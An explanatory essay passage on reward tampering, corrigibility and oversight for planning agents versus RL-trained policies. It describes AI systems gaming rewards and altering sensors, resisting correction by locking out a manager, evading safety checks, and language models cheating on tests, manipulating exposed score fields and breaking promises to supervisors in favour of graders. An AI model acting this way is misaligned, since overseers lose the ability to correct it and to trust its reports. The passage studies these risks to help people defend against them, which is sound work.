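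Turner would prefer an agent whose values influence which plans it thinks of. Such an agent might consider only a few plans and choose the one that seems best. It would also have a reason to avoid errors in its judgment, since it wants the real outcome rather than a high rating.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, agreed that fooling the rater is a serious danger but doubted that instilling values in the agent avoids it, because developers could make mistakes there too. If they accidentally reward an agent for pictures of diamonds, it may value the pictures and pursue them as effectively as it would have pursued real diamonds. He added that a rater only has to be good enough that the agent can't find its errors, and that considering just two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because safety depends on where those plans came from.

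Turner answered that small flaws in values matter less than small flaws in a rater. A person who prefers white diamonds to pink ones would still make diamonds, but a powerful search can go wrong by finding just one plan that the rater badly overestimates. This assumes that training can produce roughly right values, which Shah questioned.

To make Shah's point about where plans come from exact, suppose an agent draws plans at random from a large collection of human plans, and one in 100,000 is a disaster that the rater mistakenly gives the top score. If the agent draws 9,000 plans and takes the highest-rated one, it will choose a disaster about 9% of the time.

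In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a milder rule called quantilization. The agent picks at random from the best-rated fraction q of the plans. If disasters make up a share p of the whole collection, then

probability of choosing a disaster ≤ p / q

For the top 1% of plans, this comes to 0.1%, even though every disaster gets the top score. A "satisficer", which accepts the first plan that is good enough, has the same protection if it draws plans from the same collection and 1% of them meet its standard.

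The limit no longer holds if the agent adjusts a plan until it passes, as the cross-entropy method and gradient descent do, because the adjusted plan may be unlike anything in the collection. The limit also has to apply to whole plans, because an agent that picked from the top 1% separately at each of three steps could make a disastrous combination up to a million times more likely.

With this protection, the agent can do only about as well as the best 1% of the human plans, which may be enough to clear a table but probably not to design a new drug. For some robots, though, Liu and colleagues found that limiting the search may not reduce performance.

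### Inspecting a plan before the agent acts

A planner predicts what its actions will do before it acts, so people could in principle check its plan first. In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov (2022) argues that this would make the agent much easier to understand. If researchers could decode the world model's latent states, they could block any plan in which the model predicts a catastrophe. The plan would also explain the agent's action, since the agent chooses actions whose predicted outcomes score well on its objective. With a trained policy, researchers have to infer the goal from the network's internal activity.

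A language model's written reasoning is far easier to read than latent states, but it may not reflect how the model chose its action. MPC doesn't have this problem because the action is the first step of the plan.

Readers of Vendrov's analysis disputed how much this would help. One argued that the world model would still be a mass of numbers produced by gradient descent, like any other network. Byrnes expected interpretability to be extraordinarily hard in this design, but even harder in others.

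An inspector of existing JEPA planners would have to check plans made of numbers. A five-step plan in LeWorldModel contains 960 numbers, not counting the actions. Decoding these numbers into images loses some details and reproduces the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a glass will stay on a tray, the decoded image shows the glass on the tray, and the inspector approves the plan. Inspection can expose a harmful objective, but catching a wrong prediction requires a different model or a real test.

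MPC keeps replanning, so approving one plan also doesn't cover the next, and a person can't approve 50 plans a second. In a hierarchical planner, however, a person could approve the few high-level sub-goals, such as the choice of airport, and leave the detailed movements to an automatic check.

Vendrov also warns that the boundaries between the modules may blur. If developers train the modules together, the world model or the configurator could learn to influence the agent's behavior in ways that don't appear in the plan. A capable enough agent might also learn to predict the safety checks and get around them. He expects most dangers to come from interactions between the modules, so he thinks developers will have to test the whole system heavily in simulation, as they do with self-driving cars.

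Such testing could be very expensive. Vendrov applies a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each additional "nine" of reliability costs ten times as much. By that rule, going from 99% to 99.99% reliability would multiply the cost by 100. Developers would be tempted to save money on checks, so he thinks agreements between them would matter more if this architecture became dominant.

### Proofs of safety

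In May 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed a much stricter version of the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world and how uncertain the effects are;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes in terms of that model;
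- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or that the probability of a violation stays below a certain limit.

LeCun's agent uses its world model to find actions, while this approach uses one to check them. The AI can therefore be a planner, a policy trained by reinforcement learning or anything else, as long as the verifier can prove that its output is safe. Ideally, people could also read and check the world model, which they couldn't do with an unexplained latent space.

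Engineers had already done something similar for narrow systems. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved that the advice of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, is safe under certain conditions, and found situations where the advice didn't meet them. The proof was possible because a few variables, such as altitude and vertical speed, describe the danger well.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the broader approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program directed by Dalrymple. The verifier has since become the easiest of the three parts to imagine. When the paper appeared, it was unclear whether AI could write long formal proofs, but in 2026 models have written computer-checked proofs of major results, including Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT.

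The other two parts have had no comparable success. The 3-SAT proof is about an object that mathematicians can define completely, which they can't do for a household. A proof checker can confirm only that a robot is safe according to its world model, not that the model describes the kitchen correctly. Andrew Dickson raised this objection in 2024 and added that people often can't measure the starting conditions precisely enough for a strong guarantee about the physical world. Supporters can reply that a model with accurate margins of error would still be far better than none, as it is for aircraft. But no general-purpose AI agent has such a guarantee yet, and a specification of "harm" broad enough for one may be as hard to write as Byrnes's missing lines of code.

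### When a policy replaces the planner

LeCun's own design lets the agent bypass the guardrails. To save time, the agent trains a fast policy to copy its planner's actions. When this policy acts alone, the agent doesn't predict states or calculate costs, so it has nothing to apply the guardrails to.

The policy will usually keep its distance from people, because it learned from examples in which the planner did. But its safety then depends on whether training covered the situation, which is LeCun's criticism of safety in language models. And because search is slow, the fast policy would have to handle the sudden events in which robots are most likely to hurt someone.

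The agent could close the gap by checking each action that the policy proposes. The world model would predict what happens if the robot takes that action and then makes an emergency stop. If any predicted state broke a guardrail, the robot would stop immediately instead. For a stop that takes ten steps, the check needs only 11 predictions, while a full search can need tens of thousands. Control engineers call this a safety filter. The filter is only as reliable as the world model and the detector, but it is fast enough for many robots.

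A safety filter works equally well on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The filter needs a world model and a definition of danger while the agent acts, but it doesn't need a planner to choose the actions. Safety filters are therefore a better reason to have a world model than to let a planner control the agent.

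## Which approach gives an agent more reason to pursue reward instead of the task?

An agent can obey every guardrail and still fail if it improves the number that measures its work instead of doing the work. Safety researchers call this reward tampering. An older name, wireheading, refers to experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. They kept pressing it, even forgetting to eat and sleep.

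Take a cleaning robot with a sensor that rates the room. Each day it can do one of two things. If it cleans, the room is worth 5 to its owner and the sensor reads 5. If it alters the sensor, the room is worth 0 and the sensor reads 100. Its choice depends on how it makes decisions:

| Agent | Score for cleaning | Score for altering the sensor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that scores the predicted room | 5 | 0 | Clean |
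| Planner that scores the predicted reading | 5 | 100 | Alter |
| Q-learner that has never altered the sensor | 5 | 0 | Clean |
| Q-learner that has altered it once | 5 | 50 | Alter |

The two planners share a world model and a search procedure, and both correctly predict that altering the sensor would leave the room dirty. They choose differently because one planner's objective depends on the state of the room and the other's on the sensor reading. Knowing that an agent plans is therefore not enough to predict whether it will tamper with the sensor.

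The Q-learner uses the corridor robot's step size of 0.5, so a single reading of 100 raises an entry from 0 to 50. Until it gets such a reading, it has no reason to touch the sensor. If it alters the sensor by accident on one day in 1,000, the chance of at least one accident in the first 1,000 days is 63%. But if altering the sensor takes ten correct moves in a row, and a random choice gets each one right one time in ten, the accident will practically never happen. The planner that scores readings doesn't need an accident. Its search still has to find the ten moves, but every improvement to the search makes that easier.

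### Objectives about observations and objectives about the world

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey argued that an idealized agent built to maximize a reward signal will take control of the signal if it can. He proposed instead an "observation-utility maximizer", which applies its own utility function to whole predicted histories of actions and observations. This agent has no reason to replace its utility function, because it would judge any replacement using the current one.

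Such an agent can still fool itself if the function depends only on the latest reading. In the same year, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box" that an agent could build around itself to control everything it observes. Bill Hibbard responded in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) by scoring the agent's estimate of the state of the world, which it infers from its whole history. A robot that remembers altering its sensor would still believe that the room is dirty.

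In 2017, Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, called the problem that observation-utility maximizers solve the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem is to let people correct an agent's objective without giving the agent a reason to manipulate the correction.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) works out which assumptions each of these ideas needs. It separates tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information into points, from tampering with the function's input. The cleaning robot tampers with the input when it alters its sensor. It would be tampering with the function if it rewrote the program to return 100 points for any room.

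### The current-reward-function agent

To prevent tampering with the function, Everitt and colleagues build on a proposal that Schmidhuber made in 2007. The agent works like this:

1. Read the reward function that is installed now.
2. Predict the states that each plan would lead to, including plans that rewrite the function.
3. Score all those states with the present function, even where a plan would have replaced it.
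4. Carry out the first action of the best plan.
5. Start again, using whatever function is installed by then.

Let θ(t) be the version of the reward function installed at time t, and let k be the present. An ordinary reward maximizer adds up R(s(t); θ(t)) over the future, while a current-reward-function agent adds up R(s(t); θ(k)). The ordinary agent therefore expects 100 points from rewriting the robot's program, while the current-reward-function agent expects 0, because its present program gives 0 points for a dirty room, so it cleans.

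This doesn't protect the sensor from tampering. If the present function takes the sensor reading as its input, it gives 100 points for a reading of 100, even if the robot got that reading by tampering with the sensor. The robot needs both a present function and an input that describes the room.

The robot may also resist correction. Suppose it cleans an office, and its objective mistakenly gives 5 points an hour for throwing out the papers on people's desks. The manager will come after one hour to fix the objective. The robot would then only vacuum for the remaining seven hours, which earns 2 points an hour under the old objective. If it locks the door to keep the manager out, it loses 1 point but can keep throwing out papers. Under the old objective, it would score 39 points by locking the door and 19 by leaving it unlocked.

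| Plan | If the robot expects to change its behavior after the correction | If the robot plans as though it won't |
|---|---|---|
| Let the manager in | 5 + 7 × 2 = 19 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| Lock the door | 40 − 1 = 39 | 40 − 1 = 39 |

The robot that correctly predicts how it will behave after the manager corrects its objective locks her out. The one that ignores this change lets her in, then follows the corrected objective. Everitt and colleagues show the same contrast in a small grid world where the initial reward function wrongly rewards collecting rocks instead of diamonds. An optimal agent that anticipates the correction avoids the user and collects rocks, while one that ignores it collects diamonds as intended. An ordinary reward maximizer changes the function so that it rewards both rocks and diamonds.

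MPC tends to be safe here because it usually scores a whole sequence of actions as though the robot will carry it out. But the safety result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the manager has to switch off the robot's motors to edit its objective, the world model can predict that the robot will stop moving, which makes locking the door look useful again.

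A robot could instead treat the manager's real wishes as unknown and her corrections as evidence about them. It would then have a reason to let her in, and perhaps to leave the papers alone until she came. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent seeking information might go too far, for example by forcefully interrogating people. The designer also has to specify in advance how corrections relate to wishes, since the robot never observes the wishes themselves. If that specification is wrong, the robot could dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

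### Referring to the room through a learned model

Hibbard's solution has the same weakness as a guardrail that reads latent states, because further training can change what the numbers in the model's latent state mean. Suppose (0.9, 0.1) means a 90% chance that the room is clean, but after further training the model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still favors (0.9, 0.1) would then reward the robot for believing that the room is dirty.

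The model also has to keep track of the dirt. Training it to predict observations encourages this only when some later observation could reveal the dirt. Once the robot has fixed its only sensor permanently at 100, the model can predict every future reading without representing the room. With a second camera, or a sensor that someone regularly repairs, keeping track of the dirt would still improve the model's predictions.

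The goals of the JEPA planners that control robot arms don't clearly refer to the world either, since the planners aim for the encoding of a goal image. A robot whose goal is an image of a clean room could hold a photograph of a clean room in front of its camera. If the encoder gives the photograph and the room nearly the same latent state, this plan scores about as well as cleaning. The tests of V-JEPA 2-AC didn't give the robot arms this option, so they didn't measure this risk.

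In LeCun's full design, the world model also estimates what the sensors miss, so it could in principle keep track of the dirt behind the photograph. The planner would then be like the one that scores rooms. But explicit search doesn't guarantee this, so a designer would have to test for it, for example by checking whether the planner prefers a dirty room with a photograph to a clean room without one.

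### Does training with reward make an agent want reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the common assumption that, because training maximizes reward, an RL agent tries to get it. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The cleaning robot would be one if it preferred a dirty room with a reading of 100 to a clean room with a reading of 0.

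He argues that policy-gradient training strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded action. For the robot, this may be noticing dirt and moving toward it, which needn't involve representing reward. Such a robot might walk past an easily altered sensor for the same reason as the Q-learner that has never touched one.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They consider an advanced agent that has to learn what its goal is and that plans in an environment it doesn't fully know. In the cleaning example, the argument goes roughly like this:

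1. Whenever the robot has cleaned, the room has become clean and the sensor has given a high reading. Its experience fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the room and the hypothesis that it depends on the reading.
2. A capable agent will think of both hypotheses.
3. It can test them by altering the sensor once.
4. The test yields a reward of 100, which supports the reading hypothesis, because every reward does in fact pass through the sensor.

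The robot doesn't have to find the reading hypothesis likely. If it gives it a probability p and plans only for today, altering the sensor is worth 100p on average and cleaning is worth 5, so it alters the sensor when p is above 5%. If it plans for 100 days and can undo the alteration, a failed test costs it only one day's cleaning. A successful one earns 100 points every day. Testing is then worthwhile when

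100 · 100 · p + 99 · 5 · (1 − p) > 100 · 5

which means that p only has to exceed about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,900.

Cohen and colleagues examine short-sightedness and risk aversion as possible remedies, and these numbers illustrate why. Limiting the robot to a single day raises the threshold a hundredfold. A robot that prepares for the worst hypothesis would clean, since altering the sensor might earn nothing. The researchers also discuss imitating people, quantilization, and inferring the goal from human behavior, and have concerns about all of these approaches.

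Cohen's argument and Turner's mostly concern different agents. Turner added a note in September 2023 that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods. Cohen and colleagues assume a planner with a learned goal. MuZero and TD-MPC2, which search for actions with high predicted rewards, are simple examples. If their model of the sensor were good enough, they would alter the sensor. A planner whose designers wrote an objective about the room doesn't need to infer its goal from reward, so Cohen's argument doesn't apply to it in the same way.

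The boundary between the two cases isn't firm, because model-free training can produce a network that plans, as it did with the Sokoban network. Another network trained this way could learn to represent its grader and search for whatever the grader will approve. Model-free training could therefore produce a reward optimizer, but only if something in the training favors one.

### How training can produce a different goal

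In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the objective that training rewards from the objective that the trained system pursues. If the trained system itself searches for ways to reach a goal, that goal only has to produce good behavior during training. The goal could be the task, the reward, or something else that happened to coincide with them.

In a well-known case, an agent was supposed to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right end of the level during training, so the agent learned to run to the right, and it often ran past the coin when researchers moved it. A cleaning robot could similarly learn to look for carpets if all the dirt in its training rooms lay on carpets. In a tiled kitchen, it would vacuum the clean mat instead of the dirty tiles. The robot isn't pursuing reward, but it isn't doing the task either, even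 though its training reward was correct.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how such by-products spread. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

change in how common a trait is = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities rise together. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts involve thinking about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the average reward is 0.51, so the share rises to 11.8% after one round. If the advantage persists, it reaches about 81% after 20 rounds. The grader has never rewarded the thinking itself, only the answers.

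In a small artificial test, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* rewarded actions for a hidden quality and tracked a separate trait that the reward function ignored. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively, much as the equation predicted. It couldn't spread if no action showed it to begin with. A Q-learner that has never altered its sensor is in the same position. A language model is less protected, because it has been trained on text about sensors, graders and cheating before RL begins.

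### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

An agent might learn to pursue reward instead of the task because pursuing reward is useful in more situations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training strengthens a widely applicable pattern of thought more often than a specialized one. For example, asking "what will the sensor reward?" can help in any task, but a habit of vacuuming carpets earns reward only in rooms with carpets.

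Suppose a general strategy and a strategy specialized to one environment earn the same reward, and each update makes a strategy 10% stronger if it was useful. The general strategy starts at a thousandth of the strength of each specialized one, and the developer can run 100 updates. With one environment, all 100 updates strengthen both strategies. With ten environments that share the updates equally, only 10 updates strengthen each specialized strategy, while all 100 still strengthen the general one.

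| Number of environments | Strength of the general strategy relative to a specialized one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 |

*Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in its own toy model, where enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even when it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several RL pipelines.

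If variety in training does favor reward-seeking, developers have a problem, because variety is also the usual remedy for unintended goals like running to the right. Moving the coin during training teaches the agent to look for coins. But it doesn't correct an agent that is pursuing the grader's approval, since finding the coin earns that approval wherever the coin is.

### Evidence from language models

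An agent that wants to do the task and one that wants a good grade behave identically as long as the grader rewards the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run that contained no safety training, and did the following with each:

1. Make two copies of the model.
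2. Fine-tune one copy on invented documents which state that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Fine-tune the other on documents that state the reverse.
3. Give both copies a coding task in which the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but has to break the promise to finish.
4. Compare how often they break it.

| Stage of the run | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
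|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader far more consistently and often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader over users or developers also rose during the run, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve a grader. The documents may also have had side effects, since even the early copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise much less often than before the fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made both copies think more about honesty. This would lower both rates of promise-breaking but wouldn't explain why the gap between them grew from 16 to 78 points.

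Not all RL has this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL with automatic checks, and didn't find the effect. This was a training-course project covering one model, but it is a reason not to generalize from the o3 result. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform for the tendency to develop.

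Training on tasks that reward cheating has a larger effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an August 2026 Anthropic experiment that trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments the researchers could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It agreed to help when the researchers said they would grade it and put a visible grader in its environment.

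The closest parallel to altering the sensor is in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, where language models learned to manipulate a score field that the test environment left exposed. Some shortcuts in these tests became more common while the ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved, so a developer who looked only at that performance score would have missed them.

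Developers also have some control over whether a model pursues reward. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security startup Gray Swan reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of its tests and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while several other companies' models cheated in at least 10%. OpenAI has also found that RL on realistic scenarios designed to teach beneficial traits improved behavior in areas the training didn't cover. Good test results can't fully show that a model isn't pursuing reward, though, because a model that seeks approval would also behave well whenever it thought the test rewarded good behavior.

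These experiments show that RL can make a policy more attentive to its grader. None of them includes a planner in LeCun's sense, so they don't show how a planner would behave with the same opportunities to cheat.

### A planner with a critic trained by reinforcement learning

LeCun would still use RL to adjust the world model and the critic, so some of this risk could return through the critic. For example, if the cleaning robot plans one day ahead, it scores the predicted room with a fixed objective, then adds the critic's estimate for the following day.

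| What the critic learned from | Clean today | Alter the sensor today | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings, including one from an altered sensor | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 + 100 = 100 | Alter |
| The fixed objective's scores for the room | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 | Clean |

In the top row, the robot tampers even though its fixed objective refers to the room, because the critic refers to the reading. In the bottom row, the critic expects the robot to clean tomorrow whatever it does today. In LeCun's 2022 paper, the critic predicts the intrinsic cost, which corresponds to the bottom row if that cost describes the room. If the cost is wired directly to a sensor, the critic has the same problem as in the top row.

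Combining a planner with a learned critic can also remove the protection that a model-free learner gets from inexperience. The Q-learner's table has a zero for an action it has never tried, but a neural network critic estimates a value for every state, and the planner searches for states where the estimate is high. If the critic has learned that higher readings are better, it may assign a huge value to a reading of 100 that has never occurred, and the planner can then tamper on its first day.

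A critic can also give the agent a reason to lock the door. Everitt and colleagues point to analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may anticipate corrections to the reward function, while Q-learning may ignore them. If a critic learned from the office robot's experience as SARSA does, its estimates could reflect that the old objective's scores fell after each of the manager's visits. It would then rate a locked door highly, giving a short-horizon planner that would otherwise have let her in a reason to keep her out. Training the critic on the best continuation under the present objective, as Q-learning does, should reduce this risk.

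A planner may also take its candidate plans from a policy trained by RL, which could learn to propose altering the sensor. If the policy acted alone, nothing would check that proposal, but the planner would reject it if its world model predicted that the room would still be dirty and both its objective and its critic scored the room itself, not the sensor reading.
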